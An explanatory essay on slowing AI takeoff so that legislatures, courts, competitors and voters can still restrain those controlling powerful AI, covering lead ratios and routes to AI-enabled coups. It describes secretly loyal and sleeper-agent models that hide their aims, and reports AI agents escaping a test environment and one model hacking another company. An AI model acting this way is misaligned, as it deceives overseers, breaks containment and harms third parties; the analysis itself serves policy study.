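# Slowing AI Takeoff So That Checks on Power Keep Working

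## What slowing AI takeoff means, and which checks on power are slow

Slowing AI takeoff is a proposal to deliberately slow AI development so that legislatures, courts, competitors and voters can still restrain whoever controls the most capable systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The better-known case for slowing AI rests on the fear that people will lose control of the systems. This proposal responds to the worry that the systems will do what their owners ask, and that the owners will gain power nobody can take back from them.

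Suppose a company takes six weeks to go from its previous model to one that can find exploitable flaws in most of the software that banks and ministries run. No statute covers private possession of such a tool. A government would have to draft one, pass it, set up an office to apply it and defend it in court. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in steps after that. If a law on this tool took as long, the company would by then have used the tool, and probably several successors, without breaking any rule.

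### Takeoff, compute and concentrated power

A takeoff is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. The best-known scenario of a fast takeoff is AI 2027, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is still less time than it took to make the AI Act.

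An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. It is one way to get a fast takeoff, and people often confuse it with the milder claim that AI will soon do AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two by splitting the feedback loop into steps. Better models supply more research labor, which raises the total research effort, which produces better models. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the loop accelerates only if a doubling of inputs yields at least a doubling of outputs, over many doublings. Their example of a loop that fails this condition is the photocopier. Xerox's engineers could copy papers faster on their own machine, which must have helped them a little with the next machine, but the effect died out. For AI software, they think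 the odds of a self-sustaining loop are roughly even.

Davidson sees a possible weak point in the middle step, because researchers need compute (the computing power used to train, run or do research on AI) for their experiments. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend much of their time waiting. Davidson therefore calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable, though he expects full automation of AI research sooner than before. The dependence on chips is also why many proposals single out research compute, which a developer uses to improve AI rather than to serve customers.

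Power concentration means that a few people, firms or governments gain control that others can no longer contest. A firm with nine-tenths of a market has a lot of power, but others can still contest it if a court can break the firm up or a rival can undercut it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the extreme case, a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, among the main dangers of rapid progress, alongside the more familiar danger of a takeover by AI.

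### Slow checks and fast ones

A slow-acting check is an institution or process that can restrain power but needs months or years to do so. Statutes and court cases are examples, and antitrust cases are among the slowest. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and when the judge ruled against the company in August 2024, the remedy was still undecided. Competition is also slow, because a new company has to raise money, buy chips, hire people and train a model before it can take customers from the leader. Elections follow a schedule that emergencies don't move forward. The useful measure for all of these checks is response time, the time between a visible warning and the check taking effect.

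Some of the delay is useful, because notice periods, hearings and appeals stop officials from acting rashly or against people who have had no chance to answer. But these steps also give an institution a minimum response time, even when everyone in it is hurrying. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration during the pandemic. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

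Other checks work in hours or days, because the person or mechanism is already in place. An engineer can refuse to start a training run, access controls built into the software can prevent a single executive from copying a model or switching off its safeguards, and a director whose consent the company needs can veto a contract. Because these checks act so quickly, the overall pace of AI progress makes little direct difference to them. They fail for other reasons, such as the company replacing the engineer or an administrator granting an exception.

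Slowing AI therefore mainly helps the slow checks, though slow and fast checks are not fully separate. A slow check can create a fast one, as when a legislature requires an access control. AI progress can also weaken a fast check, such as staff refusing to cooperate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human team without AI. Staff have little leverage when they refuse if the company would happily do without them. A delay before that point preserves their leverage for longer.

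### Three levers, all of them indirect

Proposals for slowing AI rely mostly on three measures. A compute cap is a legal or technical limit on compute, which a government can set per training run, per developer or per country. A pause halts a defined kind of AI development for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively wider groups, with a decision before each step about whether to proceed. Unlike the other two, it delays release and may let development continue at full speed out of public view.

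The levers all work by delaying AI progress. Neither a compute cap nor a pause forbids a president to use AI against political opponents or a company to buy up its competitors, so rules against those acts have to come from elsewhere. If a legislature gains two years from a slowdown and passes nothing, the same people gain the same power two years later, so the value of the delay depends on what others do with it.

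Still, the indirectness of a slowdown has an advantage. A law against a particular abuse requires somebody to foresee the abuse, and nobody has a good record of foreseeing what people will do with AI systems several generations ahead. A slowdown requires less foresight, because its supporters need only believe that institutions will cope better if they see each new capability for a while before the next one arrives.

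### How the idea developed

For years, people who worried about AI rarely discussed slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that they would consider hugely ambitious technical projects but dismiss slowing down as unrealistic. Grace counted three things as slowing down, namely slowing AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Grace's methods included cutting the supply of compute by regulating production and trade. To show that restraint is ordinary, Grace listed valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, from nuclear energy to human cloning, and cited the moratorium that early recombinant-DNA researchers organized among themselves. Grace was concerned about AI seizing control, and the danger of people using AI to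 seize control entered the discussion later.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories were mostly concerned about safety, but they also objected to unelected technology leaders making such large decisions for everyone. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

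MacAskill and Moorhouse then supplied much of the reasoning about institutions. If everything sped up equally, they argue, history would take the same course in less time. But technology speeds up and people do not, so people in effect slow down relative to technology. They imagine the last hundred years with the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions would get worse, because people would have less time to understand each development and would be under more pressure to act on it.

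They recommend preparation, such as spreading data centers and chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They say explicitly that they are not arguing that faster progress is worse than the usual kind. Others argue that because institutions will lag, the technology should be slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes this argument when defending the group's AI 2040 plan for a US–China slowdown, telling Axios' *First look* that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

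### The pace in late 2026

How much time a slowdown would have to add depends on how fast AI is improving now. The most-cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025 and is now several working days.

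The doubling time can be set against the response time of a check. If a check needs R months and task length doubles every D months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) before the check takes effect. With D at 3.6 months, a law that takes two years arrives after roughly a hundredfold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, cited a doubling time of about seven months, and at that rate the same law would arrive after an elevenfold increase. Halving the pace takes the square root of the growth, so even a partial slowdown changes a legislature's position a good deal. (Task length is only a stand-in, of course. Nobody has shown that power grows in proportion to it.)

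The calculation uses only the doubling time, which is the more reliable part of METR's work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers really take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

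It is more doubtful that the trend covers the work that matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where developers have concentrated their training. METR has added tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use. The staff found none of them good enough, but the best model came close, while a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short.

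Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, Naam calculates that the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees in practice and 41 times longer than what Google sees. The gap also widened between June and October. If Naam is right, the chart overstates both how capable AI systems are in daily work and how quickly they are improving.

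Naam had very little data from Anthropic, though, and the most striking recent evidence comes from there. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

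That assessment sharply changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4 percent. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They checked the first date with several simple extrapolations, which mostly fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecast relies heavily on one partly secret report, and the forecasters themselves want a pause. But waiting for better evidence would use up some of the time a legislature has to act before such AI arrives.

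Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they reach a different conclusion. They think the pace at which AI transforms society depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. For example, a drug that AI discovers in a week still goes through years of clinical trials. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as an aim in itself. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

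Their argument is strongest in fields like medicine, where AI can have an effect only through other people's institutions. It is weaker for the company in the opening example. A developer that uses its own models for its own research doesn't need a hospital, regulator or customer to adopt them first, so the delays that limit AI's effects elsewhere slow the developer much less.

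## How the speed of AI progress affects who gains power

A developer that uses its own models for research may get ahead of both its rivals and the institutions that might restrain it. A rival with nearly equal systems can limit the leader's power, for example by finding a software flaw that the leader is exploiting or by selling the victims a defense. How close the nearest rival's systems are depends on how many months the leader is ahead and how much AI improves in those months.

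### What a head start is worth

The calculation for response times also applies to leads. If a follower is on the same path as the leader but L months behind, the leader is ahead by L months of growth, a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is again the doubling time in months. A six-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 if the doubling time is twelve months, and 64 to 1 if it is one month.

If capability means the length of task that a model can complete, and the follower can complete a one-day task, then a leader with a 1.4 to 1 advantage can complete a task about a day and a half long. With a 64 to 1 advantage, the leader can complete a three-month project.

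| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 months (the trend cited in 2025) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 128 |

Leads of four or seven months are realistic. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

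Some of these figures may understate how far behind followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. At today's doubling time, a follower four to ten months behind has between about a half and a seventh of the leader's capability. If AI capability doubled every month and the lags stayed the same, that follower would have between a sixteenth and about a thousandth.

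### Leads when growth keeps accelerating

The ratio stays constant as long as L and D do. During an intelligence explosion, D would fall because each doubling would come sooner than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy model of this in a footnote, where an economy grows as E(t) = e^(t^n), with n greater than 1, which is faster than exponential. Group A has a head start of c over group B, so A's economy is e^((t+c)^n) and the ratio of A's economy to B's is e^((t+c)^n − t^n).

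With n = 2 and c = 1, the exponent simplifies to 2t + 1. A's economy is about 20 times the size of B's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2, although neither group has changed its behavior and A is still one unit of time ahead. With ordinary exponential growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at about 2.7. The units are arbitrary, so nobody can use the model to predict when a gap becomes dangerous. But anyone who expects this kind of growth has reason to worry about leads that look harmless today.

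Even a huge lead is temporary if the follower eventually catches up, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the leader could use the interval to secure advantages that outlast it, such as mineral supplies, sites for power stations, or regulation written to suit itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. The modern Russian state still owes much of its power to that land.

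### What a slowdown does to the gap

It is tempting to conclude that a slowdown shrinks the gap. Stretch the doubling time from one month to twelve, and 64 to 1 apparently becomes 1.4 to 1. But those two ratios belong to two worlds that each have a six-month lead, and a slowdown changes the lead as well. (The calculation that follows is original, and does not come from the literature.)

Suppose a leader is six doublings ahead of a follower, each doubling takes a month, and a rule cuts everyone's pace to a twelfth. The follower now needs six years instead of six months to reach the leader's present position. The lead L grows from 6 months to 72 and the doubling time D from 1 month to 12, so L/D is still 6 and the ratio between leader and follower is still 64. In general, slowing everyone by a factor k gives a ratio of 2^(kL/kD), and the k cancels. The rule gives courts and legislatures twelve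 times as long to respond to each doubling, which may be reason enough to adopt it, but it doesn't reduce the leader's relative advantage.

Starting early helps because an equal slowdown preserves whatever ratio exists when it begins. If the leader is only 1.4 times as capable at that point, it stays 1.4 times as capable while the rule lasts. But if the rule lapses and growth then accelerates as it would have without the rule, the same gap opens, only a few years later. Starting early is also politically difficult, because the most persuasive warning would probably be a sudden jump by one developer, and by then the gap would already exist.

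A rule that binds only the leader lets the others catch up. If the leader is limited to one doubling a year while a follower six doublings behind continues at one a month, the follower draws level in about six and a half months. A ceiling on capability, which the AI 2040 plan relies on, works this way when only the leader has reached it. An equal percentage cut in everyone's research compute would instead leave the gaps roughly as they were.

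### Whether a slow takeoff prevents dominance

One objection is that even a slow takeoff could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage.

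The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. Kokotajlo is fairly confident that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. If so, a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be decisive too.

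Kokotajlo argues that a project could build such a lead by hoarding its innovations. It would use everyone else's public innovations plus its own secret ones, so it could stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Leakers and spies would still work at roughly human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

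Other projects could respond by pooling their research and excluding the leader. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work well, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking to each other. He adds that even a successful coalition would amount to one more project controlled by only a few people.

The scaling step in this argument fits the formula. Thirty years at one pace, three years at ten times that pace, and 0.3 years at a hundred times that pace all contain the same number of doublings, so they give the same ratio. But the formula also implies that a slower takeoff requires a longer lead for the same ratio. A ratio of 64 requires a lead of six months when capability doubles monthly, almost 22 months at today's pace, and six years when it doubles once a year.

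The range of 0.3 to 3 years is also very wide. If task length is a good measure of advantage, then at today's doubling time a 0.3-year lead gives a 2-to-1 advantage and a 3-year lead gives about 1,000 to 1. The leads Epoch AI has measured are mostly near the low end, so the objection depends on somebody keeping secrets much better than developers have recently.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong for a more basic reason. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the highway.

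If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research also speeds up its rival. The leader's advantage in capability then grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. On this account, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

The same correction applies to the ratio of 64 to 1, which assumes that a follower stays six months behind while the doubling time falls from twelve months to one. That happens only if each company's acceleration comes from its own work. If both accelerate for a shared reason, such as better chips that anyone can buy, a follower that was half a doubling behind stays half a doubling behind. Its lag shrinks from six months to two weeks, and the ratio stays at 1.4 to 1.

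Fast progress widens the gap between the leader and its competitors to the extent that the leader keeps what makes it fast to itself. An intelligence explosion inside one company is close to the worst case, because the company's own unreleased models would be doing the research.

In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still holds a narrower version of the objection: a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also points out that such a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in war if it could take one over through lobbying and activism.

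That seems right, and it is possible at any doubling time. But in a slow takeoff the company would have to keep its secrets for years, while staff leave and spies keep trying to steal them, rather than for only months as in a fast one.

### Three routes to a coup

Seizing one country is much easier than overpowering every rival in the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize a country using AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons design and hacking. It describes three routes: exclusive access to powerful capabilities, AI systems with secret loyalties, and AI workforces openly loyal to one leader. Slowing AI progress helps most against exclusive access and least against open loyalty.

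Exclusive access means that a few executives or officials have the strongest AI for hacking, weapons research and political strategy, while everyone else has weaker systems. Their power comes from this gap in capability. Forethought argues that if everyone had comparable systems, different actors could keep each other in check.

Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance of a burst of progress just after AI research becomes fully automated, in which better software alone produces three years' worth of progress in four months. At the seven-month doubling time of that period, three years is about five doublings, so a company with a four-month lead would be ahead by about 35 to 1. Without the burst, the same lead would put the company ahead by only 1.5 to 1. A slowdown that begins in time to prevent the burst would therefore remove most of the advantage.

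The pace of progress also affects what poorer developers can do by copying. The cost of frontier development rises about 2.5-fold a year, which drives competitors out, but the compute needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Forethought concludes that less wealthy groups can often replicate a frontier system one to two years later. If capability doubled once a year, those groups would have between a half and a quarter of the leader's capability. At today's pace they have between a tenth and a hundredth. (A slowdown that held back the copying by the same factor would, of course, lose this benefit.)

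The public is in a similar position to those poorer developers, because a company's staff can use a model before anyone else. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not yet released it in April 2025. If the delay comes from testing that takes four months however fast AI progresses, even a late slowdown reduces the number of doublings by which insiders are ahead. This benefit disappears if companies hold models back for longer, or if a government merges the field into one project. Forethought thinks centralization could create a lead of many years. Even at one doubling a year, a three-year lead would produce an 8-to-1 advantage.

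It is less clear that exclusive access alone is enough for a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says the most obvious use would be to get advice on placing loyal AI throughout the government and the army. The alternative, something like automated factories making new weapons, assumes that superintelligent AI can achieve a great deal with little physical infrastructure.

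An AI system with a secret loyalty seems to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to create one. Once the company's internal models are secretly loyal, they can build the same loyalty into later models, including ones that eventually control weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims, though in 2025 Forethought thought this deception was basic and easy to detect.

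Someone who tampers with an AI model to stage a coup has to avoid discovery until the coup, and faster AI progress could shorten that wait. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that somebody might invent a new test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plot. In a fast takeoff, the coup could be over by then. Slower progress would also keep human developers, who might notice the tampering, in their jobs for longer.

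Davidson adds that military hardware will probably run on hundreds of specialized AI systems, so a hidden loyalty would have to get past contractors and military reviewers at many points. Those reviewers would presumably catch less if they were rushed.

Slowing AI progress helps a good deal against secret loyalties, provided that somebody keeps the old models and training records and lets outsiders examine them. But if auditors rely on AI tools that are a generation behind the developer's, slowing everyone equally leaves them a generation behind. They gain only in work whose pace depends on people, such as devising new tests or interviewing staff.

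The routes can also combine. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional government project whose director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has them build a secret loyalty into every later system. The project is so far ahead that outsiders can't detect the loyalty, and the army deploys the resulting drones. With a smaller capability gap, security tests might have detected it, so a slowdown that weakens exclusive access also gives some protection against secret loyalties.

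A leader could create an openly loyal AI workforce without secrecy or better technology than opponents have. For example, a head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers are supposed to, and get enough support to push this through. Davidson told AXRP that such a leader wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. Opponents with equally good AI could do little about it, since they can't install their own software on government-owned robots. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of the army could be enough if the rest do nothing.

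Slower progress still helps somewhat. It delays the point at which machines can replace soldiers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has long restrained leaders. It may also make governments less hasty. Forethought describes a scenario in which a military buys robots amid rising tension with a rival power and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

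The Cuban missile crisis suggests how haste can affect such decisions. The crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

But a gradual takeover can also proceed during a slowdown. Heads of state who dismantle democracies often spend years filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example on AXRP is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader partway through this process could use a two-year delay in AI to finish it, and would then meet less resistance once robots were available. In China and Russia, where Davidson thinks the leaders have already completed half the steps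 or more, extra time might not help at all.

The best protection against a robot army openly loyal to one person is a rule about who commands it. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their systems from several independent suppliers. Davidson is not confident that current US law forbids a robot army loyal to the president alone, since the Constitution was not written with one in mind. These rules would work at any speed of AI progress, as long as a legislature adopts them before the robots enter service.

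## What legislatures, courts, markets and voters could do with more time

Most restraints on people who control powerful AI depend on timing, such as whether a legislature adopts rules on military robots before the robots enter service. The response time of a slow-acting check is the total time it takes for somebody to notice a development, for the people responsible for the check to work out what it means and decide what to do, and for somebody to enforce the decision.

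A check can prevent a lasting change only if its response time R is shorter than the window W, the time between a visible warning and the point when the change becomes irreversible. If the pace of AI progress sets the length of the window, slowing AI by a factor of k makes the window k times longer, and the check can respond in time if k is greater than R/W. With a window of six months and a response time of four years, AI progress would have to slow at least eightfold. METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months would then have to lengthen to about 29 months.

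The eightfold figure assumes that the slowdown starts at the moment of the warning. If it starts three months later, the remaining three months have to stretch to 45, which requires a fifteenfold slowdown. If it starts after five months, the required slowdown is 43-fold, which is practically a pause. If the slowdown requires a new law, passing that law may take as long as passing the rule that the slowdown is meant to allow time for. So legislators would need to have the slowdown in place, or at least ready to start, before the warning comes.

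### Legislatures

The European Union needed nearly four years to bring large language models under its AI Act. The European Commission's original draft had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, negotiators agreed on rules for such models in December 2023, and the rules applied from August 2025. The Act let the Commission fine developers for violations only from August 2026, 45 months after ChatGPT's release. The process took this long even though EU legislators were already working on an AI law when ChatGPT came out.

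A legislature needs information as well as time. Any member of parliament could try ChatGPT, but legislators learn about an unreleased model only from its developer, an outside tester or a leak. If the developer keeps the model secret, legislators find out late, and a slowdown can only extend the time they have left to respond.

A legislature needs a majority as well as time, and in the United States the majority has been harder to get. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that each company may slow down on its own but that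 antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to do so.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Congress is also considering a bill to ban superintelligent AI. It could pass a short waiver in weeks if enough members wanted one, so extra years would help only if members changed their minds or voters replaced them.

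### Courts

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* shows how long a court can take over a fairly simple complaint. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained an AI search engine on material its contractors had drawn from those headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued on May 6, 2020, according to National Magazine's *The battle for legal information*.

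In 2023 the trial judge largely declined to rule without a trial, because the two sides disputed the facts. In February 2025 he revised that decision and ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first American ruling on fair use and AI training data. The appeals court heard the case in June 2026 and upheld the ruling on September 29, more than six years after Thomson Reuters sued. That did not end the case, because the appeal covered only two legal questions that the trial judge had sent to the appeals court early.

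The appeals court called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS's system returned passages from existing judicial opinions and generated no text of its own, so the ruling settles little about the chatbots that were released while the case was pending.

Thomson Reuters also had advantages that someone worried about concentrated power may lack. It owned a registered copyright, which gave it standing to sue, and the copying left evidence. The trial judge compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude ROSS's side had copied 2,243 headnotes. Nobody owns a comparable right to stop a company from becoming too powerful, and the harm may be hard to prove until it is too late.

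The suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 has to deal with both problems. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

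Private plaintiffs can use the unfair-practices law only if they have lost money or property. That is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, a claim Swenson (2026) describes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The nonprofits mostly allege dangers to public health and computer systems. A suit about the companies' power over everyone else would need a different legal theory, and it isn't obvious which one.

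A judge can issue a temporary order long before the final ruling, so a suit could in principle restrain a company within weeks. Florida is trying this. It sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*), and in late September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. As of November 13, the judge had not ruled. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models, but the motion did not cause the pause. Fortune had already reported one on September 26, after the company's AI agents escaped a secure test environment.

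State governments can establish standing more easily because they can sue on the public's behalf. Tuoi Tre News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If a judge granted that request, the order would apply directly to AI self-improvement, the process most likely to shorten the time other institutions have to act.

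### Markets

ROSS was also a competitor, and it failed long before the courts ruled. Three University of Toronto students founded it, it advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. LawNext's *Legal research company ROSS to shut down* (2020) reports that the lawsuit left the company unable to raise money or explore a sale. Its platform closed on January 31, 2021, less than nine months after Thomson Reuters sued and four years before the ruling that it had infringed.

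The courts may well have been right about the copying. But even if ROSS had won, the victory would have come too late to bring its customers back. A lawsuit that ends a start-up may be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue. Competitors can restrain a market leader only while they can pay their bills, so they need capital as well as time.

A slowdown gives newcomers to frontier AI more time to raise money and hire people, but they also need compute. If the slowdown works by rationing chips and the established companies hold most of them, a newcomer may not get enough to compete. Competition also depends on customers being able to switch. A ministry that has built its procedures around one company's system won't switch merely because a rival has caught up.

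### Voters

Voters need an election to act, and they need to be paying attention when it comes. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. By luck, midterm elections were less than four months away. The Democrats, who Swenson notes stress the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress. If the incident had happened in December, voters would have waited almost two years for their next chance to change Congress.

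Even so, the election decided only who sits in Congress. The new members take office in January 2027, and President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. He has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has expressed some openness to guardrails. Except in local votes on data centers, Americans had to choose between candidates who also differed on many other issues. A voter who cares about AI but more about rent may choose a candidate who opposes any AI law.

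### Why deliberation is slow, and whom speed favors

Much of this slowness is deliberate, though understaffing and bad habits explain some of it. William Scheuerman, a political scientist, argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* that the separation of powers is meant to let the executive react quickly while legislatures and courts take time to think. Alexander Hamilton defended the same division in *Federalist No. 70* in 1788. He wrote that a single president can act fast and in secret, but that haste usually does more harm than good in a legislature, where quarrels between parties restrain the majority and make members reconsider.

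A law binds even the people who voted against it, so it makes sense to let them argue against it before it passes. Governments could respond faster without hearings and appeals, but their responses would be less fair.

When events speed up, power tends to move to the executive because it can act in time. A legislature that can't keep up may pass a broad law and leave the details to the president. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force in a short text that named no country. Presidents of both parties relied on it for the next two decades, and Congress found it hard to take back the power it had handed over.

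Constitutions also become outdated sooner when society changes faster. Their drafters have to foresee social and economic trends for an indefinite future, as Scheuerman notes in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002). Formal amendment is cumbersome, so fast change favors ways of adapting a constitution that involve less public participation. If the US Constitution doesn't make clear whether an army of robots may be loyal to the president alone, the president's own lawyers may be the first to answer the question.

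Fast AI progress can concentrate power even when a government responds in time. Suppose a president takes over a company's dangerous system by emergency order. The order restrains the company, but the president now has the system, and the legislature and courts are as slow as before.

Scheuerman's history also gives some reason for calm. Economic life has been speeding up for well over 150 years, through railroads, telegraphs and computers, and many liberal democracies have survived it, though often with stronger executives. The theory explains a gradual shift of power better than a sudden collapse, and it doesn't identify a speed at which legislatures lose their influence.

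Politicians facing this problem have two options, according to a summary of the debate by the European Consortium for Political Research. They can speed up their own decisions and deliberate less, or they can use their authority to slow down the rest of society and lose some efficiency. Slowing AI applies the second option to one technology.

### Whether anyone would use the time well

Institutions can easily waste extra time. If a legislature has no majority for any rule, no slowdown is long enough for it to act. Slower progress could also make legislators less anxious, and they often wait for another incident before acting.

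That kind of waiting increases the slowdown needed. Suppose that two of the 48 months in the earlier example are spent waiting for the next AI model to confirm the warning. An eightfold slowdown stretches those two months to 16, so the response takes 62 months and misses the 48-month window. The slowdown would have to be more than 11.5-fold. If the waiting takes six months or more at the original pace, any slowdown lengthens it at least as much as it lengthens the window, so no slowdown is enough.

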